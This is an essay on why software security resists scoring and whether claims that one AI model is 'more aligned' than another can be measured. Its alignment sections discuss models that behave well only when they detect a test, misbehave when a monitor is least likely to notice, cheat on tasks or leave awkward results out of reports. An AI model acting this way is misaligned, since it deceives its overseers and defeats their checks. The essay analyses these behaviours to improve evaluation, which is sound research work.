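# Measuring how secure a system is, and whether "more aligned" has a scale

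## What a measure of security would have to say

A security metric is a number or grade for how well a computer system would withstand attack. Other branches of engineering have such measures. Engineers can calculate a bridge's load limit from its materials and design, without testing a copy to destruction. A safe's rating gives the time it will hold out against a burglar with stated tools. Software has no equivalent. A bank choosing between two payment systems can find out each one's price, speed and number of flaws fixed last year, but it will have no figure for how hard either is to break into.

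Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew this contrast in 2006. That year he also took the sceptical side in the keynote debate at the first MetriCon, a workshop on security metrics. Andrew Jaquith of the Yankee Group held that metrics are "nifty" and Bellovin that they are "too hard", according to the talk titles recorded by USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Bellovin's reason, roughly, is that software is brittle, so one well-placed attack can defeat a defence that looked strong.

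The safe's rating is the number of minutes a safe holds out against a particular burglar with particular tools. Because it is measured in minutes, it does more than rank safes. A buyer knows that a thirty-minute safe holds out twice as long as a fifteen-minute one.

A software buyer would like to know the residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm that remains after the maker has fixed every known flaw and put every safeguard in place. Nobody can measure this risk directly, because much of it comes from flaws that nobody has found yet. People therefore measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one they can't measure, such as the number of places where outside data enters a program or the hours a hired attacker needs to get in. Jansen (2009), in *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares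 assessing security to judging wine, where either a panel of experts gives scores in a blind tasting or somebody measures a property of the wine that seems to go with quality. Software assessors use both expert scores and measured properties.

### Scales, and the sums they allow

A marathon has all the kinds of scale that matter here. The number on a runner's bib belongs to a nominal scale: it tells runners apart and does nothing else, and runner 200 is not twice runner 100. Finishing places form an ordinal scale. First beat second and second beat third, but the gaps may be one second or ten minutes, and the places give no hint of which. Running times form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that four hours is twice two hours. (Between these comes the interval scale, like the time of day at which each runner crosses the line. Differences mean something there, but noon is not "twice"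 six in the morning.)

The distinction matters when somebody does arithmetic with the grades. Suppose an assessor grades two products on their login system and their encryption, writing 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Product A gets 1 and 3, product B gets 2 and 2, and both average 2. But the grades only show an order, so the assessor could just as well have written 1, 2 and 10, which would give A an average of 5.5 and B an average of 2. With 1, 9 and 10, A would still average 5.5 but B would average 9, even though neither product had changed.

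According to Jansen, evaluators commonly use expertise and intuition to rank systems and then assign numbers to the ranks, and the size of the gaps between those numbers probably means nothing. Some evaluators also combine the numbers in weighted formulas. The first version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula for grading the severity of software flaws, gave identical scores to flaws of plainly different severity, and its maintainers had to revise it. Jansen also cites the proceedings of a 2001 workshop, which describe "security metrics" as a common but improper name for the subject and give "Quantification or Ordering" as the preferred phrase.

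A security measure that starts out ordinal may still develop into a finer one. People could tell warmer from colder long before they could measure temperature, and Jansen takes some encouragement from that. But thermometers also give readings that people can agree on. Jansen asks that different competent evaluators get the same result from a security measure, and that the same evaluators get it again on a second attempt. Penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, sometimes fails the second requirement because so much depends on the individual tester's talent.

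### What a buyer or regulator would ask

The INFOSEC Research Council's *Hard Problem List* (2005), written by the main funders of information-security research in the US government, lists questions that officials and company heads could not answer. Is the organisation more secure than it was last year? How does it compare with its peers? How secure is the product it is about to buy, and what would one more tool add? Answering these questions takes three kinds of measurement, which need different scales.

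Comparing two systems requires only an ordinal scale, provided that both face the same threat in the same use. That condition matters because, as Jansen points out, the same platform holding equally sensitive data may be adequate for one organisation and inadequate for another with different enemies and a different tolerance for loss. A single figure for the product, like a bridge's load limit, may therefore be the wrong goal, and a rating with stated conditions, like the safe's, seems a better model.

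Measuring a trend over time requires a scale that stays the same. But knowledge of a system's weaknesses usually grows, so an assessor who returns after two years will tend to give unchanged software a lower mark, because the earlier one was too generous. For this reason Jansen concludes that no metric gives the security of a system "in an absolute sense". Raw counts are no easier to interpret. If antivirus software catches more viruses this month, attacks may be increasing, the software may have improved, or some other defence may have begun to let more through.

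An expected loss is the most demanding of the three, and the most useful. It multiplies the yearly chance p of each kind of incident by its cost L and adds the results, giving p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … . A hospital with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $5 million outage and a 20 per cent yearly chance of a $100,000 data leak has an expected loss of $100,000 plus $20,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of the outage is worth up to $50,000 a year to the hospital, which can compare that figure with the supplier's price. This calculation needs ratio scales for both chance and cost. It can't be done with grades, because half of "medium" has no meaning.

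The chances are harder to estimate. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, divides cyber risk into the system's vulnerability, the consequence of a compromise and the threat from attackers. Its report, *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), adds that such risk does not behave like the risks that actuaries price from past data. Unlike storms, attackers choose their targets, and the INFOSEC Research Council had already observed that better protection for one target often sends them to another. So p depends on the defences of other targets as well as on the system's own.

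The council dismissed the phrase "n percent secure" as meaningless, because a small change in assumptions can reduce 99% to nothing. For example, once someone publishes a working attack, every copy of the system is open to it.

Governments want the same three things for whole countries. Scott (2025) argues in *Counting the Costs*, a policy report for the Atlantic Council, that policymakers cannot tell whether cybersecurity is improving or deteriorating, or which of their measures help. Scott wants them to count harms, from stolen money to lost secrets, as the most important outcome. This aims at the right quantity, but it measures losses after the event, and the buyer has to choose before it.

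### An open problem since the 1990s

None of this is new. *Infosec Research Council Hard Problems List* (Maughan, 2006) describes the INFOSEC Research Council, which dates from 1996, as a roundtable of government investors in security research. The council began its first list of hard problems in 1997 and released it in 1999 (the National Academies give 1995), with "Metrics for Security" as the last entry. The last of the eight problems in the revised list of November 2005 was how to measure the security of large systems with hundreds to millions of users.

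That second list came with a target, taken from the Computing Research Association, of making the quantitative management of information risk at least as good as that of financial risk within ten years. The 2008 financial crisis later made that a less impressive benchmark. The council had doubts about the analogy, because financial models deal in more or less continuous quantities, whereas changing a single bit in a program may make a very secure system entirely insecure. It also warned that metrics do harm, because developers tune their systems to satisfy the metric and evaluators stop looking for flaws that it leaves out.

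In a 2009 report for NIST, Jansen reviewed the large evaluation schemes of the previous quarter-century, from the US Defense Department's criteria of 1985 to the international Common Criteria, and judged that each had had only limited success. Measurement had gone better with small components such as cryptographic modules, which evaluators could assess more cheaply and quickly than whole products containing them. The results could not simply be combined, though, because two systems separately judged secure can form an insecure one when connected. *Enterprise Level Security Metrics and Usability*, a page on a US Department of Homeland Security research programme, set a lower standard, asking for "rough comparisons of security between systems" as a minimum. It still found general agreement on meaningful metrics hard to reach.

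The latest official statement is the National Academies' 2025 list of ten problems. The first, "Risk assessment and trust", starts with the difficulty of evaluating a system's security at all. The National Academies find few predictive security metrics that are "reliable, quantifiable, and repeatable", and they contrast software with a rope, whose tensile strength an engineer can predict from a model and then confirm by testing. They add that speed and availability can draw attention away from security because they are easy to measure. They consider many of the problems on the lists from the 1990s and 2005 still unsolved, in theory or in practice. Metrics came last on both of those lists and first on the 2025 list, though the numbers may be labels rather than a ranking.

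Researchers have made progress on particular attributes of security. Those who tested people's passwords found that long passphrases can be both memorable and secure, and NIST changed its guidance. Some programming languages now rule out whole classes of memory error. But a buyer cannot add these gains up into a measure of the risk that remains. According to the National Academies, this is a commercial problem as much as a scientific one, because it is hard to reward anybody for providing security without good ways to measure it.

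### A model that its maker calls the most aligned

Developers of artificial intelligence now make similar claims about how aligned their models are. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on very large amounts of data. No programmer wrote the rules it follows, so nobody can look them up. Alignment resembles security in covering untested situations, because a secure system must also withstand attacks that nobody thought of.

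Developers gather evidence by running behavioural evaluations, which are fixed sets of test situations in which people or other programs grade the model's conduct. For example, they might give the model a task that it cannot complete honestly and record how often it cheats. At release, they publish the results and a description of their safeguards in a document called a system card.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A page for business customers a week later repeats the phrase and also calls Astra "our most aligned model yet". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, makes a narrower claim, that Astra is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. OpenAI thus compares Astra variously with every model in the world, with its own models,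 and with a single older model.

All three statements are ordinal, and an order requires either a single measure or a rule for combining several. The launch page has a table of six alignment tests without a total, and OpenAI gives competitors' scores on only one of them, all for three Anthropic models. If one model does at least as well as another on every test, the order between them on those tests is clear. If each does better on some tests, the order depends on how much weight each test gets, and the page gives no weights. Such mixed results are possible. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than Sol was, and whether that should count against Astra's alignment depends on how alignment is defined.

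In a simulation of past work tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Flags are a count with a true zero, so one model can meaningfully have half as many as another. Applying "half" to alignment would require assuming that flags are proportional to the harm a model would do in use, including in untested situations. Critics have criticised this step. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* rejects qualitative claims about alignment that rest on counts from everyday tasks, and makes the same criticism of Anthropic. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the most consequential evidence for Astra's alignment "questionable at best".

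Whether the evidence is good depends on the tests, but we first need to ask on what scale one model is more aligned than another. Security researchers have been asking the same kind of question about their own measurements since the 1990s.

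## Theoretical arguments that security cannot be scored

Some security researchers believe that attempts to score security have failed and that more effort will not help, at least while people build software as they do now. If they are right, AI developers may face the same obstacle in measuring alignment. Whether they do depends on what each argument assumes, because some arguments make assumptions about attackers, and a model can go wrong without an attacker.

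### Brittle software, and layers that do not add up

Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, compares software with walls. A wood-frame wall with two-by-four studs and 3.5 inches of mineral wool has a fire rating of one hour. Using two-by-six studs and 5.5 inches of insulation raises the rating to two hours. Bellovin would like a similar rating for software under attack, but reluctantly concludes that this is impossible without a major change in technology.

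Bellovin starts from the premises that all software has bugs and that anything that can go wrong will (Murphy's law), and infers that some bugs in security software will be critical to security. Even a carefully audited program may therefore contain a hole that nobody suspects and that an attacker can exploit very quickly, and no metric measures how much effort a clever attacker would need to find it. One example is the Witty worm, a self-spreading program that entered computers through a flaw in BlackICE, the firewall installed to protect them. A wall rated to hold for an hour might last a few minutes less if its insulation has a thin patch, but a single bug can remove all of a program's protection.

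Bellovin doubts that combining several defences multiplies their strength. Suppose a lock has three dials of ten digits each. If it opens only when all three are right, a thief may need 1,000 tries. If each dial also clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve them one at a time and needs at most 30. Layers of software are like the clicking lock, because an attacker who has broken one layer can start on the next, so the total effort is only the sum of the small efforts needed for each. An attacker can also buy a copy of the system and practise on it at home, as Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out in 1974.

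Even adding up the strengths of the layers may overstate a system's security, since layers sometimes interfere with each other. Bellovin cites a clash between Java, a language used for small programs in web pages, and the part of a firewall that handles file transfers. Bellovin adds that there is no science of how security mechanisms combine.

Jonsson and Pirzadeh, in *A Framework for Security Metrics Based on Operational System Attributes*, reach a similar view from the study of dependable systems. They hold that protection depends on having no weak mechanisms, so adding stronger ones does not necessarily help. If an attacker has three routes into a company's network that take 400, 300 and 2 hours, the average is 234 hours, but the attacker needs only 2. Doubling the longest time to 800 hours raises the average without making the network any harder to break into.

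The network in this example does have a correct score, 2 hours, but an assessor who has not found the quickest route will report 300 hours. Bellovin's premises make it likely that some unknown route exists, but they give no way to estimate its length and do not prove that it is always short. Experiments with attackers are needed to find out whether real defences are as easy to break as Bellovin supposes. Bellovin also allows for two possible solutions: software that repairs a hole after an attacker has gone through it, and a method of combining layers so that their combined strength exceeds the sum of their separate strengths.

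### What an observation can show

Bellovin's argument would no longer hold if somebody learned to build sturdier software. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes an argument that would still hold, because it concerns what anybody can observe. A successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but if nobody has seen an attack succeed, the system may be secure or may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

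Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, builds on this asymmetry. People who call a system secure are predicting that it will avoid bad outcomes. A prediction that something will happen, with no date attached, can be confirmed but never refuted. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that a six-character password will be guessed, because the break-in may come next year.

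No observation can refute the claim that some measure X is necessary for security. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure in this sense. One successful attack on a system that has X, however, can refute the claim that X is sufficient. New evidence can therefore show that people need more protection than they thought, but not that they need less.

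Herley applies the same test to the more modest claim that X improves security. Suppose that people who use X suffer as many break-ins as people who don't. A defender of X can reply that it helps only in an emergency, as lifeboats help only if the ship sinks, or that attackers may have found an easier way in for the moment. The defender can also reply that the attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, a trial with a million users on each side would produce about one victim a year in the unprotected group, too few to distinguish from chance. If no result could count against X, the claim that it improves security is unfalsifiable too.

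One can make security measurable by redefining it. If a password's security is the number of guesses it withstands, anyone can measure it with a cracking program. But that number doesn't predict whether an attacker will guess at all or will instead trick the user into typing the password on a fake page. One can also define a secure system as one that meets a list of design goals, then check it against the list. But an attacker could still get in by doing something the list's writers had not considered.

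An assessor who awards points for each safeguard has to decide how many each deserves. These weights are hard to justify because, Herley argues, claims that a safeguard is necessary can be compared only by how plausible their assumptions are. Herley cites a survey of 231 experts who differed greatly in the importance they gave to various pieces of advice for ordinary users. Unfalsifiable advice also accumulates. Someone who followed the rule of using a separate random password for each of 100 accounts, at 40 bits each, would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π.

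Herley's argument still allows one kind of score, a claim that events can contradict. Examples are "Fewer than one in a thousand of these accounts will suffer a hijacking next year" and the claim that users of X will suffer fewer hijackings under stated conditions. Herley considers probabilistic methods very useful in practice if they assume attackers with realistic limits on knowledge and money. The argument therefore rules out certifying a system as secure without a time limit, but not measuring its rate of harm.

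Spring, Moore and Pym reject the philosophy behind such arguments. Their paper, *Practicing a Science of Security*, replies to common complaints that security research is not or cannot be scientific. It traces many of these complaints to Logical Empiricism, a school of philosophy whose views later scholars have largely modified or rejected. Spring adds on Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, that security work already looks a lot like other sciences. This may well be true, but Herley had declined to take a side on whether falsifiability marks the boundary of science. Whether or not it does, people will go on paying for a useless measure if nothing could reveal that it is useless.

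In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) agrees that no guarantee about a real system is final, but offers a more constructive response. Researchers should treat each successful attack as a counterexample, and repair both the system and the method that failed to find the flaw. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net that fishermen can keep improving, though some fish will always slip through. This seems to be sound advice for making software safer, but it doesn't produce a score, because the number of flaws found doesn't by itself show how many remain.

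### The assumptions inside a number

In 2011 Bellovin returned to the subject with Salvatore Stolfo and David Evans. They observed that a metric reduces a complex system to a single value, which requires simplifying. Each simplification rests on an assumption about the system or its attackers. A wrong assumption makes a measurement inaccurate in most fields, but in security an attacker can also look for the places where the assumption fails and exploit them.

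One example is address space randomisation, a defence in which the operating system places parts of a program at random positions in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim. The number of possible positions could serve as a score, but only if the attacker has to guess the whole position and can't learn it any other way. With 16 random bits there are 65,536 positions, and an attacker who guesses blindly would need about half that many tries on average. A separate bug that reveals one address can reduce those thousands of tries to one. Many real versions of this defence turned out to be much weaker than the number of positions would suggest.

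The same thing can happen to a mathematical proof. Böhme describes seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. They proved that information could not leak between programs in ways their security policy forbade. Four years later, researchers published an attack called Spectre. Modern processors save time by running instructions that may turn out not to be needed, and this leaves tiny timing differences that an attacker can use to work out a secret. The proof was still logically valid, but it had not covered timing, so real computers running seL4 could leak secrets.

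Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans also argued that an accurate metric would imply that somebody could identify every vulnerability in a program, and its owners could then repair them all. This seems too strong, since a biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching each one. Their stronger argument is that such estimates need a more or less random sample. Attackers and testers find flaws where they look for them, and the defender rarely knows what an adversary will target or how much effort they will put in.

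### Where a scale does exist

Of all the parts of computer security, cryptography has the best claim to a real scale. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and its work factor is the number of steps the best known attack needs to unscramble it without the key. Cryptographers express the work factor in bits, where n bits means 2ⁿ steps.

Suppose that the best known attack on a cipher is to try every key, and that an attacker can try a trillion keys a second. A 64-bit key has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so trying them all takes about seven months. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, and trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years. On average, the attacker will find the key halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking the 128-bit key takes 2⁶⁴ times as much work, although the key is only twice as long. The amount of work is therefore a ratio scale.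 A key also behaves like the lock whose dials must all be right at once, a property that Bellovin says layers of software lack.

However, the scale depends on the best known attack. If a mathematician finds a better one, the work factor falls even though the cipher has not changed. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the same two key lengths to show a second condition. If "more secure" just means "having a longer key", then a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key by definition, and a buyer learns nothing from the statement. It becomes useful only with an assumption about the world, for instance that the attacker will try to guess the key. If the attacker steals the key from the user's laptop instead, the extra 64 bits add no protection.

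The software around a cipher offers many such ways past it. If a faulty random-number generator can produce only about a million different keys (2²⁰), our attacker can try them all in a millionth of a second, even if every key is 128 bits long. Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on a version of SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, that cryptographers had already proved secure. The proof had not modelled how real programs report errors, so attackers could send small pieces of scrambled text, watch how the receiving computer reacted, and extract a little information each time. According to a National Academies study from the 1990s, cryptography could not have fixed 85 per cent of reported vulnerabilities, because they came from errors in coding or configuration.

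The work factor does not apply to this software because nobody can state the attacker's whole task. Someone attacking a cipher has to recover a key or a message from specified information, and mathematicians can count the steps in the known methods. Nobody has a complete list of the ways into a web browser, so nobody can calculate how much work the easiest one takes. The proofs are still useful. Herley and van Oorschot say that a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", which leaves an assessor with fewer things to check.

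Reliability engineering offers another possible scale, based on probabilities. Engineers measure a machine's mean time to failure, and they calculate its availability by dividing that figure by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A server that runs for 990 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99 per cent of the time. Jonsson and Pirzadeh would use such measures for a system's behaviour, but would measure its protection by attackers' effort instead of operating time. They think a single figure combining all these measures would be hard to define.

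Reliability figures depend on a stable pattern of use. If a program fails on one input in a million and ordinary users send inputs more or less at random, each input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. An attacker who knows a failing input will send it every time, so the chance of failure becomes one. A long run without failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for inputs like those in the run.

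### The same premises applied to alignment

An AI model can do harm through misuse, when somebody tricks or directs it into doing so, or because it is misaligned. Misuse involves an outside attacker, such as a person who rewords a forbidden request until the model complies, so the arguments about security apply to it with little change. Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) criticises standard AI tests as narrow and often contaminated because they have been published. Its executive summary, reproduced in Schneier's *On AI Security* (2026), recommends good assurance processes instead, but warns that even these will not provide a security meter.

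Misalignment may involve no attacker. A model may fail because it meets a situation unlike those in training, or because its own aims differ from its developers'. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly distinguishes fragility, where a model has learned habits that fit only the test conditions, from strategic dependence, where it uses signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different contexts. The two can produce identical test results.

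Bellovin's point about brittleness applies partly to alignment. It seems safe to assume that every current model misbehaves in some situations, and small differences between situations can matter a great deal. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the context openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when a context with the same meaning lacked the signal. The training aimed at this result, so the experiment shows that such models are possible, not that they are common. The idea that a system can fall from full strength to none applies less well. A software flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a model that lies about one failed task may behave well on the next thousand. The damage from one lapse depends on what the model was doing and what it had access to.

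The argument about layers also changes when there is no attacker. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, and a separate monitoring program misses one case of misbehaviour in 100. If the failures are independent, undetected misbehaviour occurs in one task in 100,000, so the protection multiplies, as Bellovin wished it would for software. But the failures may have a common cause. If unfamiliar tasks confuse both the model and the monitor, the monitor might miss half of the cases, and the rate would be one in 2,000. If the model has aims of its own, it may misbehave precisely when the monitor is least likely to notice, as a disloyal employee might, and its failure rate on ordinary tasks would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

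Herley's asymmetry applies almost fully to alignment. A developer can observe that a model cheated, but no number of honest answers shows that it will never cheat. Santos-Grueiro puts this in mathematical terms. Let θ and θ′ be two different descriptions of how a model behaves in every possible interaction, each of which gives a probability to every possible set of test results D. If P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D that the test can produce, then no analysis of the results can tell the two apart. For example, if a test does not include handling a company's accounts, a model that is honest everywhere would get the same marks as one that is honest everywhere except when it handles those accounts.

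Santos-Grueiro's main theorem concerns models that can respond to signs that they are being tested. Under its stated assumptions about how varied the models' behaviour can be and how much the evaluator can observe, good behaviour in a finite test shows that a model belongs to the group that would pass, but not that it is aligned. Showing alignment would require ruling out every other description of the model, which is more than a buyer needs. A buyer needs good reason to think the dangerous descriptions unlikely, and evidence from inside the model might help with that. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations and put bounds on how a model behaves under the conditions tested.

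Alignment is harder than Herley's case in one respect. Herley assumes people will recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. A bank customer usually notices an empty account, but a user may never notice that a model's confident report left out an awkward result. Two competent graders may also disagree about whether the model did what its user intended, because nobody wrote the intentions down in full.

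The warning about assumptions also applies to misalignment, where an assumption can fail without anyone attacking it. A developer who estimates misbehaviour from a set of test tasks assumes that future tasks will resemble them. New customers with new kinds of work can break that assumption by accident. Models that recognise tests can also break it, by behaving differently when they think nobody is checking.

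Alignment does not yet have an equivalent of the cryptographer's work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. One could count the attempts a person needs to get a forbidden answer, but this measures resistance to misuse. When nobody is trying to make the model fail, there is no attacker's effort to count. Reliability theory fits better, at least for failures that come from fragility, because ordinary users are not searching for the worst input. However, it depends on a stable pattern of use, and people keep giving new models new tasks.

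Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans hoped that relative measures, such as comparing a system with a modified version of itself, might succeed where absolute ones fail. When an engineer adds one defence to a web server, the assessor knows what has changed. But retraining can change a model's behaviour in many places at once, so a new version may lose the faults that its developer measured and gain others that no test covers. Herley's remedy of naming the outcome, the conditions and the period is more promising here. Test results could contradict the claim that Astra will draw fewer flags than Sol on the same set of tasks, but they can't contradict the claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model until OpenAI specifies what result would count against it.

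## Counting entry points and flaws

An assessor can compare two versions of a system without attacking either, by counting the points through which an attacker can send data to the system, receive data from it or act on it. These points make up the system's attack surface. Microsoft tried this in 2003. Howard, who worked on Windows security, wanted to measure the attack surface as a number. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) advised installing only the features of a product that one needs, so that less code is open to future attack.

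### Adding up the ways into Windows

Howard's number was the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, or RASQ. He listed 17 features that attackers often use, such as guest accounts and files that anyone can change. He then refined the method with Pincus and Wing, and *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* added three features for scripts that run inside web pages and emails. Each instance of a feature has a weight, and the RASQ is the sum of the weights.

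An open socket, where a program listens for messages from the network, counts 1.0. A named pipe, a similar connection that outsiders usually can't reach over the internet, counts 0.8. A service, which is a program running in the background, counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it has an administrator's powers. A machine with ten open sockets and five services that have both of these properties scores 10 × 1.0 + 5 × 2.1 = 20.5 on these features. Turning off two of the services lowers the score to 16.3.

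Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3. Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, scored 342.2. Windows Server 2003 scored much lower in its default state, and switching on IIS raised its score only a little. Howard and colleagues compared these results with the history of two worms, Code Red and Nimda. The worms had put NT 4.0 machines at far greater risk with IIS than without it, which is consistent with the scores.

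Howard and colleagues also measured machines that an administrator had "locked down" by following Microsoft's security checklists. This lowered the score from 598.3 to 395.4 on NT 4.0 and from 342.2 to 305.1 on Windows 2000. They report that Code Red did not affect locked-down machines, and treat this as evidence for the metric. But a locked-down NT 4.0 machine, at 395.4, still scored worse than a default Windows 2000 machine, at 342.2, and the worms did affect many Windows 2000 users. The totals put these two machines in the wrong order for Code Red because the worm needed one particular entry point, while the total depends on all of them.

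At the launch of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said that it had "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than an edition of NT 4.0. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, quoted the claim and responded, "What?" Howard and colleagues, who invented the metric, warn that the total adds up things with different units. If system A has N open sockets and no weak accounts, and system B has no open sockets and N weak accounts, the two may get the same total although an attacker would approach them quite differently. They recommend comparing one kind of feature at a time, and call it "a big mistake" to compare the totals of Windows and Linux. A default score also stops being accurate for a machine once its owner starts turning features on.

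### Three totals instead of one

Howard's list came from past attacks on Windows, so it would not suit another kind of program. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a more general method that starts from the program's code. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons* (Manadhata, Wing and colleagues, 2006) applied it to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two free programs for transferring files to and from a server.

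The assessor first lists three kinds of resource. Methods are the functions that take data from outside the program or send data out. Channels are the connections the program opens, and data items are the files and other stored records it reads or writes. Each resource then gets a weight equal to its damage potential divided by the attacker's effort. For a method, damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access an attacker needs to reach it. A function that runs as "root", with full control of the machine, scores 5 for damage. If anyone can reach it without logging in, the effort is 1 and the weight is 5. If the attacker must log in first, the effort is 3 and the weight is about 1.7. The assessor adds up the weights within each kind and keeps the three totals separate.

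| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit points, simple count | 107 | 119 |
| Methods, weighted total | 322 | 392 |
| Channels, weighted total | 1 | 1 |
| Data items, simple count | 42 | 44 |
| Data items, weighted total | 18.9 | 17.6 |

The paper also prints 312.99 for ProFTPD's methods, but its list of entry and exit points gives 322. ProFTPD has the smaller attack surface for methods and Wu-FTPD has the smaller one for data items, so neither is better overall. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the buyer. Someone who fears that an intruder will take over the whole machine should compare methods and choose ProFTPD, while someone worried about the stored files should choose Wu-FTPD.

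The weights matter, because a simple count of data items would have favoured ProFTPD. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They ranked the levels of privilege and access and then chose numbers to fit, so the numbers have the same weakness as any arithmetic on ordinal grades. To test their choice, they separately doubled all the numbers, doubled the largest and halved the smallest, and the two programs kept their order each time. But the first test could not have changed the order, since doubling both damage and effort leaves their ratio the same.

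A different change reverses the result. The researchers gave the powers of an ordinary logged-in user a damage score of 3, below ProFTPD's special account at 4 and root at 5. A score of 1 would keep the same order but lower Wu-FTPD's total for methods from 392 to 273. ProFTPD's total would stay at 322 because none of its functions run with those powers. Wu-FTPD would then have the smaller attack surface in both methods and data items.

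As a check, Manadhata and colleagues counted published flaw reports. Wu-FTPD had more in all three databases they searched, by 1 to 0, 4 to 2 and 7 to 3. This agrees with their totals for methods, but the support is weak because the databases may well list some of the same flaws, and with only two programs a random guess would be right half the time.

### A small surface over bad code

The size of an attack surface doesn't reflect how well the programmers wrote the code behind each entry point. Suppose program A has four entry points, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. Program B has ten, but its programmers were more careful, so the chance for each is 1 per cent. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, for A and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent, for B. A is therefore more than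 three times as likely to have a usable flaw, even though its attack surface is less than half the size of B's.

The metric is better for judging a change within one program. If A's owner closes two of its four entry points, the probability falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The owner can tell that closing them helped without knowing the 10 per cent figure, as long as the change did not make the remaining code worse. So the count is a reasonable guide for an engineer deciding what to switch off, but a poor one for a buyer choosing between two suppliers.

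Munaiah and Meneely later objected, in *Beyond the Attack Surface*, that software systems are much more complicated than their surfaces. They scored each function and file by how close it is to an entry point and how likely a random walk through the program's calls is to reach it. The scores can direct a reviewer to the most exposed code, but the reviewer still has to read that code to find out whether it contains a flaw.

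### More flaws or more searching

Counting the flaws themselves seems more direct. When somebody reports a flaw in a published product, an authorised organisation can give that flaw a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Anyone can count the entries for a product or a year.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found monthly entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The year's total later passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which cites the security company VulnCheck. Software can hardly have become twice as bad in a few months, and VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

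The number of flaws reported is the number present multiplied by the share that searchers find. If a program has 1,000 flaws and searchers find 5 per cent in a year, they report 50. The maker fixes those, which leaves 950. If the searchers then get better tools and find 10 per cent the following year, they report 95. Reports have nearly doubled even though the program has fewer flaws.

The number of recorded flaws also depends on the counting rules. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), an online tool for exploring CVE records, breaks down the counts by reporting organisation. According to @IT's *Claude Mythos発表後、CVEが異常増加 7月は発表前の5倍に* (2026), the 21 large organisations that Epoch AI tracks published about 2,500 serious flaws in July 2026. That was roughly five times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands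 of serious flaws. Epoch AI notes the timing without claiming that AI caused the rise. @IT attributes an earlier jump to a change in counting. In February 2024 the developers of Linux gained the right to issue CVE numbers and began giving them to many bugs that had not received one before, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Some flaws are never counted, because cloud companies often fix their own software without requesting a CVE number.

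Security specialists have long disagreed about how much a bad record means. On the mailing list Bugtraq, Christey (2006), of the research organisation MITRE, argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* that a long history of bugs does not show how secure a product is now compared with others. Christey would rather ask who has audited the product, how thoroughly, and how complicated the remaining flaws are. Cowan (2006) replied in *Re* that past performance is very often one of the best predictors available. In Cowan's view, a product's security changes only when something happens to its development, such as the developer learning about security or a new maintainer taking over, and even then it changes gradually. Cowan is probably right about products that receive steady attention, but the amount of attention can change much faster than the code.

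*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of flaws fixed at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people fixing them. This may mean that more workers fix more flaws, or that Mozilla assigns more workers when there are more flaws to fix. Either way, an outsider can't tell from the number of fixes how many flaws are left.

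### What seven years of OpenBSD could establish

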